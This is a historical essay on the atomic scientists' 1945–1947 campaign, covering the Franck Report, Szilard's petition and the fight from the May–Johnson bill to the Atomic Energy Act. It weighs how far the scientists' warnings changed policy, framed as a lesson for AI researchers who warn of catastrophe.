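# What the atomic scientists' advocacy achieved, and what it teaches AI researchers who warn of catastrophe

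## The atomic scientists and what they asked for

The atomic scientists' movement was a political campaign by people who had worked on the Manhattan Project, the secret United States programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It was most active from the autumn of 1945 to 1947. Its members lobbied Congress, gave lectures, wrote for newspapers and founded a journal. They wanted to keep the armed forces from controlling atomic energy, end wartime secrecy in physics, and prevent a nuclear arms race by putting an international body in charge of the most dangerous work.

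The political scientist John Mark Hansen presents the movement as a model for artificial intelligence (AI) researchers. In The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, he argues that people who create a revolutionary technology have the expertise and the duty to help society deal with its dangers. He credits the atomic scientists with a part in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in later test bans and arms-control agreements, and even in the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The last claim is large, and Hansen does not compare what happened with what would probably have happened if the scientists had stayed quiet. That comparison has to start with who they were and what they wanted.

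### The Manhattan Project and its Chicago laboratory

The project grew out of a warning by scientists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split more atoms, would probably yield large amounts of power and might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The Hungarian émigré physicist Leo Szilard helped him draft the letter. Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, an official US Department of Energy history, that Szilard and his fellow refugees feared German scientists would build a bomb first. But the Germans were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the start.

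By then the American programme had grown to 125,000 people and $2 billion, according to Time magazine. Most of them did not know what they were building, according to the Gilder Lehrman Collection's *The Association of Manhattan District Scientists*, and only a select number of scientists, officers and politicians knew about the whole project. The movement came from the scientific staff, a small part of the workforce.

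Chicago's part of the bomb project came early. The University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, whose name was a cover, had to find a workable way to produce plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago, IL*. On 2 December 1942 its physicists achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. By 1943 the main effort had moved to the production plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, and to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb and remained under pressure until they tested it in July 1945. Hansen writes that the scientists who stayed in Chicago had time to think about how governments would use what they had made.

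In July 1944, a year before the first atomic bomb test, Chicago scientists issued a "Prospectus on Nucleonics". It combined plans for atomic research with a call for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict, according to the Atomic Archive's online edition of *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1945 a Chicago group under the physicist James Franck sent the government the Franck Report, which argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. Szilard followed in July with a petition. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Chicago Met Lab's Legacy*, more than 150 project scientists signed it, including 70 who worked at Chicago.

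*The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004), an undergraduate thesis that relies heavily on Alice Kimball Smith's standard 1965 history, points to wartime working rules as well as spare time. At Chicago and at Clinton Laboratories in Oak Ridge, the Army had let scientists learn little beyond their own tasks, and the staff came out of the war suspicious of military management. At Los Alamos, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that scientists with clearance could discuss their findings with one another. His staff were readier to believe him in October 1945 when he told them that the War Department's plans for atomic energy were tolerable. Drueding adds that scientists at Clinton had worried about the postwar world for three years. The lull in Chicago's work helps to explain why debate began there, but wartime grievances better explain which laboratories fought hardest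 afterwards.

### The organisations

Scientists at most of the large laboratories formed associations within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Association of Los Alamos Scientists dates from 30 August 1945, according to its entry in SNAC, an online directory of archives. The association's members believed that their special knowledge gave them political responsibilities beyond those of ordinary citizens.

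The Atomic Scientists of Chicago followed on 26 September. The catalogue entry for the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists of Chicago records, 1945-1955* describes a group open to any past or present scientific employee of the Manhattan Project who had worked on some aspect of the bomb. Its constitution committed it to working out what scientists thought about their responsibilities and to educating the public. About 200 people joined, some 90 per cent of the laboratory's scientists, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Atomic Scientists' printed and near-print material records, 1945-1959*. In December 1945 the group began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which was at first little more than a newsletter.

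Oak Ridge had separate groups for laboratory scientists, production scientists and engineers. They merged in June 1946 into the Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists, according to the UC San Diego Library's *Elwin H. Covey. Association of Oak Ridge Engineers and Scientists Files, 1945-1947*. The movement also spread beyond the project's sites. In late 1945, staff at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the Association of Cambridge Scientists. The American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946* lists the group's papers.

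For almost two months the new groups kept quiet in public. Szilard later wrote that the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve", and Drueding traces the order to General Leslie Groves, the project's military commander. They broke their silence in October, when the War Department's bill on atomic energy, the May–Johnson bill, came before Congress. By 31 October, in Drueding's account, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Other accounts date the founding to 30 November. On 6 January 1946 the federation changed "Atomic" in its name to "American". SNAC's *Federation of American Scientists* (2016) dates it from that year and describes it as a federation of seven associations.

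The movement's people were young, and only six of the 23 delegates at the Washington office in November 1945 were 35 or older. In January 1946 the Federation's witness before the Senate claimed that more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers supported a bill on civilian control. That was a lobbyist's count of supporters, a looser category than members. By 1948 the Federation had about 2,500 members in twenty local associations. These numbers are small compared with the workforce of 125,000, but not compared with the number of people who understood the bomb. The Chicago figure of 90 per cent suggests that in some places the movement included nearly all of those people.

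Money was a constant difficulty. Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which raised funds for the other groups. It began in May or June 1946 (accounts differ, and SNAC's *Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists* gives June) and dissolved in September 1951. Half of its eight trustees, though not Einstein, had worked directly on the Manhattan Project. The committee set out to raise $1 million for public education about atomic energy. It did well at first, but the American Institute of Physics notes that one of the groups it supported, the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, had financial trouble throughout 1947 and 1948. According to Drueding, political pressure and lack of money had more or less shut the movement down by 1950.

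### The three demands

The demand for civilian control brought the scientists into open politics. They wanted a civilian agency, instead of the armed forces, to run the laboratories and hold the materials and weapons. They objected to the Army partly because of their personal experience of it. They also considered how other governments would interpret American law. Howard Curtis, a physicist in the Oak Ridge group, said that a foreign scientist who saw the War Department's bill would conclude that the Americans were getting ready to bomb his country.

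The scientists also wanted freedom from secrecy. After the war, physicists who had returned to their universities did not know which subjects the Army would let them study. Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world* described some of them turning to cosmic rays and mathematical computations, hoping these subjects were innocent. The scientists said that secrecy would slow research, in which they had a professional interest. They also made a political argument, that voters could not judge decisions about atomic energy if the government hid the facts.

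International control mattered most to them. It meant that an international body would own or supervise all atomic activity that could lead to bombs. Some members went further and called for a world government.

The demands rested on one argument. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so scientists in other countries could rediscover what the Americans had found, and the United States had no lasting secret to protect. Franck and his colleagues had already written in June 1945 that the only real secret of the bomb was that it worked. There was no military defence against atomic bombs, and the scientists expected none. A country that could not keep the bomb from its rivals or protect its cities from attack would build more bombs, and its rivals would do the same. Only international control could prevent this race. The Emergency Committee included most of these steps in a list of six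 propositions that it called facts "accepted by all scientists". The list ended with the claim that there was no solution except international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

On this view, the two domestic demands served the international one. If there was no secret to keep, strict secrecy would do a lot of harm and gain only a little time. And if an arms race was the main danger, an atomic programme run by generals would bring it closer.

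The argument is strongest where it depends on physics. The scientists were as expert as anyone alive on its first step, that other countries could build a bomb. But the last step, that rival governments would let an international body own their mines and reactors, does not follow from the fact that a monopoly cannot last, and the scientists' training gave them no way to know whether Stalin would agree. The argument also left open how long the monopoly would last. An official who expected it to last for many years could accept everything the scientists said about physics and still reject their policy. The Emergency Committee nevertheless called the whole list fact, including the parts its members only hoped were true.

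The demands also differed in who could grant them. Congress could grant civilian control and looser secrecy, and the scientists soon learned how to lobby it. International control required the Soviet government's agreement, and the scientists had no means of reaching that government. Drueding similarly contrasts the established channels for national policy with the lack of any clear mechanism for changing policy worldwide.

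### The people

Most of the movement's leaders were lesser-known Manhattan Project scientists. Szilard, its most restless organiser, had pressed for the bomb in 1939, tried to stop its use in 1945, and carried copies of the May–Johnson bill back to Chicago that October. Franck, a German émigré, had served as an officer in the unit that introduced chlorine gas to the battlefield in the First World War, and came to regret it deeply. Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist at Chicago, edited the *Bulletin* with Hyman Goldsmith and then as editor-in-chief from 1949 until his death in 1973, according to the University at Albany's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1945-1973*. Edward Condon, briefly Oppenheimer's deputy at Los Alamos in 1943, was among the movement's leaders and later headed the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory, where he faced accusations of disloyalty.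 Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, was a trustee of the Emergency Committee.

Oppenheimer's role in the movement is harder to judge. He directed Los Alamos from 1943 to 1945 and chaired the main scientific advisory committee of the new Atomic Energy Commission from 1946 to 1952, according to SNAC. Smith regarded him as a helpful elder statesman to the movement. Drueding disagrees, because Oppenheimer repeatedly tried to calm the younger scientists and to keep them from opposing the War Department in public. She has good evidence that he shared much of their aim but disliked their methods.

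Niels Bohr, the Danish Nobel laureate, had tried private persuasion before any of them. In 1944 he urged both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, and both refused. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had run the government's wartime science, sat on the committee that advised the Secretary of War on the bomb. Groves defended military secrecy and became the movement's chief opponent in the armed forces. Edward Teller, another of the Hungarian refugees who had warned about Germany in 1939, later became the leading scientific advocate of the hydrogen bomb.

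### Timeline, 1945–1954

Most of the political dates below come from Drueding. The date of the first test comes from the Department of Energy (2013), the date of the Senate's confirmation hearings from *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), and the dates of the Oppenheimer hearing from *The Manhattan Project*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July 1945 | The Manhattan Project explodes the first atomic bomb in the Trinity test, in New Mexico |
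| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 30 August 1945 | Scientists at Los Alamos form their association |
| 26 September 1945 | Scientists at Chicago form theirs |
| 3 October 1945 | The May–Johnson bill comes before Congress |
| By 31 October 1945 | Scientists from the main laboratories gather in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists |
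| December 1945 | The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* begins publication |
| 22 January 1946 | Senate hearings open on the McMahon bill for civilian control |
| 16 February 1946 | News breaks of a Soviet spy ring in Canada |
| March 1946 | A US government panel that includes Oppenheimer completes the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on international control |
| May or June 1946 | Einstein and others set up the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists |
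| June 1946 | The United States puts the Baruch Plan, an amended version of the report, to the United Nations |
| 1 August 1946 | President Harry Truman signs the Atomic Energy Act, which creates the civilian Atomic Energy Commission |
| January–March 1947 | The Senate holds confirmation hearings for the Commission |
| Spring 1948 | Talks on international control at the United Nations end in deadlock |
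| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| September 1951 | The Emergency Committee dissolves |
| 12 April–6 May 1954 | A government board hears the case against Oppenheimer, who then loses his security clearance |

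## What it means for a warning to have influence

Hansen credits the atomic scientists with results as different as an American statute and eight decades without nuclear war. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because "influence" can mean at least four things. People notice a warning when someone with the power to act, or the wider public, hears it and roughly understands it. It reaches the agenda when officials decide they have to answer the question it raises, for example by putting it to a committee. It changes a decision when officials choose differently than they would have without it, and it changes the outcome when events then turn out differently.

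Szilard's efforts in the spring of 1945 show that a warning can stall early, even after an influential person has noticed it. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Szilard wrote a memorandum on the postwar dangers of the bomb and had Einstein ask Roosevelt to see him. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. By Szilard's later account, Byrnes thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Byrnes also refused to show Truman the memorandum, according to *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016).

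Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. Officials can debate a question at length and then do what they had always meant to do. A government can change its policy and still not get the result it wants if that result depends on another government.

### The counterfactual test

A warning changed a decision if the decision would probably have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 1945 without the scientists' warnings, so the answer is always a judgement of likelihood. Useful evidence includes what officials had planned before the warning arrived, whether other people were pressing the same point, and what reasons officials gave at the time. The same test applies to whether a warning put a question on the agenda, since officials may take up a question for reasons of their own.

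Whether a warning had influence is a separate question from what would have happened if officials had followed it. Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, writes that the Truman administration might have prevented the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki if it had heeded the Franck Report. That claim is about how good the advice was, and it could be correct even if the report had no effect.

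### The Franck Report

Franck chaired a seven-member committee at the Chicago laboratory that included Szilard, Rabinowitch and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Rabinowitch drafted the report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb in Japan. The seven wrote it for the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy and whose members included Byrnes, Bush and Conant.

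*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise nuclear attack on Japan could ruin any chance of a treaty against nuclear war, because other governments would not trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The report recommended that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, then the name of the wartime alliance. It said the United States might still use the bomb on Japan afterwards if the allies and American public opinion approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

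The Franck Report also considered what the United States should do if a treaty was unlikely. In that case even a demonstration would start the arms race sooner, and the country might do better to wait and build up its lead. The report outlined two methods of international control. An international board could ration uranium ore, or it could allow unlimited production and keep account of every pound mined. The report also warned that the American monopoly would last only a few years.

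Arthur Compton, who directed the laboratory, forwarded the report to the War Department on 12 June with a covering memorandum. Byers believes that he meant to weaken its effect. Compton assured Stimson that a panel of scientists would deal with the matter within days, and he claimed that the report omitted considerations that she says it contained. *false dissenters* (2001), an essay in *American Diplomacy*, adds that Compton's summary made the Chicago group look like opponents of any use of the bomb in war, which they were not.

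It is uncertain how much of the report Stimson read. According to the same essay, Compton sent it to Stimson's assistant, George Harrison. But Burr's (2005) collection of declassified documents, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, lists a memorandum of 26 June in which Harrison summarised the report's basic arguments for Stimson. So the warning reached at least Stimson's office, and probably Stimson himself.

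The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel had four members: Compton himself, Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence, and Enrico Fermi, who had supervised the first reactor. The panel replied on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which was less than two pages long and did not name the Franck Report. They acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed about the bomb's first use, and advised telling Britain, Russia, France and China about it beforehand. On the demonstration, they wrote that "we can propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". They saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use, but ended by saying that they claimed no special competence in political, social or military problems.

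The Panel answered a different question from the one Franck had raised. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016) point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* that the Chicago group wanted to show the bomb to allied governments to prepare for arms control. The Panel asked whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, which is much harder to achieve with a demonstration. A night explosion over Tokyo Bay, for instance, would have faded to a tenth of its peak brightness after about eight seconds, and few officials would have seen it. Von Hippel and Yoshida think that bombing a forest near Tokyo might have done as much to end the war as the attacks on two distant cities.

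On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the Panel. The idea of a demonstration had received a formal reply from expert advisers, so it had some place on the agenda, but it did not change the decision.

There is good evidence that the decision was already settled. *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*, a history from the US Army's Center of Military History, records that planners had a list of possible Japanese targets by the end of 1944 and that a bomber squadron was trained for the task. On 1 June 1945, ten days before Franck's group finished, the Interim Committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Accounts differ on whether the group knew this. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton reported the committee's conclusion at Chicago before the group formed, but Byers thinks Compton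 told the senior staff about the committee and left out its advice.

Historians disagree about how much was left for Truman to decide. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin, as Burr summarises them, hold that he made a real choice. Barton Bernstein thinks Truman took the use of the bomb for granted, and Robert Norris describes the decision as one "not to override previous plans". If Bernstein and Norris are right, a warning in June had to stop a plan already under way, which is harder than influencing a decision that is still open.

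Senior officials accepted much of Franck's analysis but rejected his recommendation, and they already knew the most accurate part of his warning. Bush and Conant had told Stimson in September 1944 that secrecy had limits and that an arms race was a danger. In a short memorandum he gave Truman on 25 April 1945, which Wellerstein reproduces in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Stimson wrote that the United States could not expect to keep its monopoly indefinitely and that the weapon might destroy modern civilisation.

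One piece of the scientists' advice did match what the Interim Committee recommended. On 21 June the committee proposed that Truman tell Stalin about the atomic project at the coming conference of allied leaders in Potsdam. Many of the scientists wanted this, and the Panel had just advised something similar. But the committee had already discussed informing the Soviet Union on 31 May, and Stimson and Truman had talked about it on 6 June, before the Franck Report existed. The Chicago group therefore deserves very little of the credit, though the Panel may have strengthened the case.

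So a warning can be sound, come from people who know the subject as well as anyone, and still not change the decision. This case is an imperfect example, though, because the government did consult the best-placed experts. Its panel, which included the director of Los Alamos, disagreed with the Chicago scientists. They disagreed mostly about what a demonstration would achieve and how other governments would react, and neither group claimed authority on those questions. Franck and colleagues had written that they did not presume to speak authoritatively on national and international policy.

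A warning can also identify a danger correctly but propose a remedy that wouldn't help. Von Hippel and Yoshida doubt that holding the bomb back and offering international control would have prevented the arms race, given Stalin's paranoia. They also suspect that the horror of Hiroshima created a stronger taboo against nuclear weapons than restraint would have. If they are right, following the scientists' advice might have changed the decision without improving the outcome.

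### Szilard's petition

Szilard next tried to reach President Truman with a petition. In the 3 July version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. He collected 59 signatures at Chicago, then rewrote the petition to win more. Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July. The signers conceded that atomic attacks might be an effective method of warfare, but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities himself.

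The military stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Teller took a copy to Los Alamos but did not circulate it, because Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying that kind of political pressure.

The petition then had to go through official channels. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, it passed from Szilard to Compton, then to Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project, and then to Groves, who held it until August. An assistant in Stimson's office filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Distance was probably not the obstacle, although the museum says Stimson was still in Europe with Truman. Stimson's diary, as quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008), has him at the War Department on 1 August, discussing another atomic paper with Groves and Harrison.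 In any case, the military had completed the order for the attack on 25 July, so a petition that arrived in August was too late to affect it.

The petition had no influence on the decision to use the bomb, since Truman did not read it. But part of what it asked for came about. In late July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which set out terms for Japan's surrender, and Japan had not accepted them when the first bomb fell. The petition did not cause the declaration, though someone who compared only the petition with later events could think it had partly succeeded. Burr's documents show that a government committee was already drafting the declaration on 29 June, four days before Szilard's first version of the petition.

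Wellerstein gives some reason to think the petition could have mattered if Truman had read it. He argues that Truman wrongly believed in late July that the target would be purely military. On 10 August, after the second bomb, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. He might have responded to a plain statement of what an atomic bomb does to a city, but the petition said little about that. Even Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who sat on the Interim Committee, had no more success than Szilard when he argued on 27 June for warning Japan in advance.

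Szilard wanted to persuade, but he also thought it would matter if many scientists went "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bombs in that phase of the war. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded colleagues that people widely condemned Germans who had not protested against Nazi crimes. Judged by the aim of going on record, the petition achieved something as soon as scientists signed it.

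The Franck Report failed as advice but later became useful as evidence of foresight. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify it in January 1946, as part of the Chicago scientists' campaign for civilian control. The officer who handled the request thought the scientists wanted to show that they had seen the political problems before the bombs fell. The *Bulletin* printed the report in May, with cuts. Censors had removed one sentence that, as far as Wellerstein can tell, expressed the fear that other nations would see America as "a nascent Germany".

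### Haas and Kingdon on when officials listen

The political scientist Peter Haas gave a general account of when officials listen to experts in his introduction to a 1992 special issue of *International Organization*. He described an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. He argued that officials who face a complicated and unfamiliar problem do not know which policy serves their own interests, so they turn to such a network for an explanation. Its members then shape how officials understand the problem and which options they consider. Their influence can last if some of them take government posts.

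Haas's account predicts that officials will heed scientists when the officials are uncertain, the scientists agree among themselves, and some of them have access. In June 1945 the scientists had access through the Panel, but they did not agree, and the officials were fairly certain about using the bomb. They were much less sure how to deal with the Soviet Union afterwards. They received the advice about telling Stalin better than the advice about a demonstration, which fits the theory. But the argument becomes circular if we infer that officials felt certain from the fact that they ignored an expert, so the evidence of how certain they were has to come from somewhere else.

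John Kingdon emphasized timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams: problems that people think government should address, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, which includes elections, public mood and changes of administration. Sometimes a crisis or a political change briefly opens a policy window, and an advocate with a proposal ready can join the streams. Kingdon also found that academics and other specialists have more influence over which alternatives are discussed than over which subjects government takes up.

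In Kingdon's account, good advice has no effect unless a policy window is open. The Chicago group had proposals ready in June 1945, but because of secrecy there was no public problem to attach them to and no open political process to advance them. Congress did not know that the Interim Committee existed. A secret military decision in wartime is very different from the cases Kingdon studied, so his account fits it only loosely.

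The theories differ on what scientists should do while they wait. If Haas is right, experts can gain influence without a public crisis by agreeing on an analysis and placing people in offices where officials are unsure what to do. Kingdon's theory implies that agreement and access achieve little until events open a window, so scientists prepare best by having a workable proposal ready. After Hiroshima, the scientists had a public problem, a Congress that had to pass a law, and legislators who knew almost nothing about atomic energy, so under both theories we would expect them to have done better than before.

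## Civilian control of atomic energy

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. Ten months earlier he had asked Congress to pass a War Department bill that would have allowed military officers to run the atomic programme. The atomic scientists set out to defeat that bill, and the change is good evidence that they altered a government decision. But other people opposed the bill for their own reasons, and the Act carried heavier penalties for disclosing secrets than the bill it replaced.

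### The War Department's bill

According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Army lawyers drafted the May-Johnson bill in the last weeks of the war, with help from Bush and Conant. It went to Truman through the State Department, and he urged Congress to pass it quickly (Atomic Archive, *The May-Johnson Bill*). Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945.

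The bill would have set up a part-time commission, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the programme from day to day. The commission would have held all ores, plants, patents and technical information, and had authority over any research, on any scale, that involved splitting atoms or changing one element into another. It could have banned the release of any information it chose. Anyone who broke a security rule would have faced up to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, or up to thirty years and $300,000 for passing on information with intent to endanger the United States.

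Accounts differ on how large a role the military would have had under this arrangement. *Introduction of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Garisto, 2021) describes a commission of military and civilian experts. An early draft had reserved four of nine seats for the armed forces. Drueding finds that the bill as introduced neither required nor barred officers in the two full-time posts, and she does not regard it as an open grab for military power. Herbert Anderson, a visiting Los Alamos physicist, reported that Chicago scientists expected the administrator to be an Army man and his deputy a Navy man. They also expected the part-time commissioners, who would have other jobs, to leave most decisions to these two men. The scientists were guessing about the appointments, but their guess was reasonable given who had written the bill.

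May's House Military Affairs Committee held one day of hearings on 9 October and then closed them. Groves, Bush, Conant and Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor as Secretary of War, all testified in support of the bill. The haste hurt the Army badly. The *Chicago Sun* accused the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress, and the scientists ended their public silence.

### The split of October 1945

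On 11 October Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram for public release. They said that research would suffer if Congress delayed, and that the bill represented "the fruits of well-informed and experienced consideration". Compton, the fourth member of the Scientific Panel, did not sign and later criticised the bill's secrecy rules before Congress.

The telegram was meant to calm the younger scientists, but it angered many of them. Anderson wrote to the chairman of the Los Alamos association that he thought "these worthy men were duped" and had never had a chance to see the bill. According to a popular rumour, Groves had described the bill to the panel aloud and left out the possibility of military control. Drueding found no proof of this, though she thinks the panel members' later conduct is consistent with it. Oppenheimer told a congressional committee that he did not know much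 about the bill, but that "you could do almost anything under that bill". He still supported it, with an amendment to protect research.

The two sides disagreed about trust, not physics. The senior scientists had worked with Groves and the War Department for years and trusted them to use wide powers sensibly, but most of the younger ones did not. Oppenheimer was also right to worry about delay. Wellerstein notes that when the new civilian commission took over in 1947, its chairman, David Lilienthal, found that the wartime plants and laboratories had decayed appreciably.

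More scientists opposed the bill than supported it. *Atomic Scientists Form Federation*, a press report of 8 November in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, claimed that over 90 per cent of the 1,300 scientific workers who had produced the bomb had formed the new Federation. The bill's supporters were more famous, so a congressman could find an expert for either position.

### Stopping the bill

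By 15 October several scientists were working from an informal headquarters in the Wardman Park, a Washington hotel. They called on members of Congress, wrote for newspapers and asked supporters to send letters. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Chicago group also got help from Edward Levi, a law professor, who argued that the government could not support a bill that judged how best to carry out research.

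The scientists' protests were the main reason the House committee reopened its hearings for a second day, when Szilard, Anderson and Compton testified. TIME's *The Guilty Men*, written during the dispute, described the committee as "flooded with scientists' protests" and reported that some scientists had talked of violating the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. In the week of 22 October, the committee narrowed the commission's powers and softened the secrecy rules.

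Opposition continued after the changes. On 23 October sixty scientists, educators and civic leaders sent Congress a telegram opposing the administrator's powers. But two hundred people from universities and research institutions around Los Angeles, including Oppenheimer, wrote in favour of the bill, calling themselves "private citizens". In early November the administration began to withdraw its support. By December so many senators opposed the bill that the Senate did not discuss it.

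### The McMahon bill and the spy news

Meanwhile, senators had been competing for control of the subject. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* recounts that Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, tried and failed to create a joint committee of both houses. Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, then persuaded the Senate to set up a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and chaired it. Scientists were the main witnesses when the committee began hearings on 27 November, and they also taught the senators some elementary physics.

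On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, which met the scientists' main objections to the Army's version. Full-time civilian commissioners would run the programme, information would be open unless the commission restricted it, and any later international agreement would override the law. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), released on 2 February, Truman said that the commission should consist "exclusively of civilians", though he did not want to exclude former members of the armed forces. The only real resistance so far had come from James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, who wanted a formal link between the commission and the military. On 14 February even Patterson testified in favour of civilian control, though without much enthusiasm.

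Two days later the press reported that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring and arrested 22 people. The case had begun when Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet official in Ottawa, defected. Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the story, although he was not much alarmed by it, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered really important. The news helped him against people who wanted less secrecy. He publicly blamed "loose talk among irresponsible scientists" for recent leaks about the bomb. Letters to Congress supporting the McMahon bill slowed to a trickle almost overnight.

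On 12 March Vandenberg proposed a military board that could look into every matter before the commission. The commission would have had to consult the board on anything the board thought related to defence. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to try to limit the board's powers. He won the support of General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, and then agreed a new wording with Vandenberg that confined the board to military applications. The Senate committee accepted the new wording on 2 April, with McMahon abstaining.

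That month the senators also rewrote the section on secrecy. They changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and reversed its default, so that atomic information would be secret until the commission released it. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their own objections and get the bill passed as quickly as possible. The Senate approved it by voice vote on 1 June.

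The House was more hostile. Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stall the bill by alleging subversive activity at Oak Ridge, and members added seventy-one amendments before passing it on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. The scientists sent telegrams to the members of the committee that had to reconcile the House and Senate versions, and visited or telephoned them. The committee rejected a House plan to put military men on the commission, but it kept the death penalty for some disclosures and a large role for the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Both houses passed the final text on 26 July.

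The table compares the two bills, as Drueding and others describe them, with the text of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

| | May–Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | Part-time commission with a full-time administrator and deputy | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time commissioners |
| Place for serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | None on the commission | One heads the weapons division, and others sit on a Military Liaison Committee |
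| Atomic information | Commission can ban any release | Open unless the commission restricts it | Secret unless the commission releases it |
| Heaviest penalty | 30 years and $300,000 | No more than under the existing Espionage Act | Death |

### How much the scientists changed

Groves had assumed that Congress would more or less accept the Army's recommendations, and at first he seemed to be right. Then the scientists protested, the House committee reopened its hearings and amended the bill, and Truman changed his position. Truman wrote to McMahon that he could now be more specific because of "additional technical information and expressions of public opinion" from the hearings. Scientists had supplied much of that information and had worked hard to rouse public opinion. A president's public letter is weak evidence of his motives, but Truman's explanation is consistent with the order of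 events.

Two senators also helped the scientists' cause. Vandenberg held up the May–Johnson bill in the Senate, apparently because he wanted a new committee to handle it, and that dispute would have slowed the bill even if no scientist had come to Washington. McMahon was ambitious and, in Wellerstein's account, saw that he could "jump into the limelight" by making atomic energy his issue.

Lawyers elsewhere in the government helped too. The catalogue of AIP's *Byron S. Miller papers* lists drafts of the Act and links Miller, a lawyer, to the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which managed the return to a peacetime economy. Atomic Insights' blog post *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition* calls him one of the people most responsible for writing the law. Truman's letter also raises administrative concerns that had little to do with the scientists'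 campaign. He wanted only three commissioners because larger groups had proved unwieldy. An official could have disliked a part-time commission with a powerful administrator under it on management grounds alone.

Without the scientists, Congress would probably have passed an amended version of the Army's May–Johnson bill in 1946. Vandenberg could delay that bill, but his March amendment showed that he was not opposed to military influence. McMahon's committee would have had little public support and probably no bill so different from the Army's. So the lobbying very likely changed who could sit on the commission and whether they worked full-time. It made less difference to civilian control in the broad sense, because the May–Johnson bill also allowed civilians to lead the commission. McMahon had an interest in presenting the dispute as one between civilians and soldiers.

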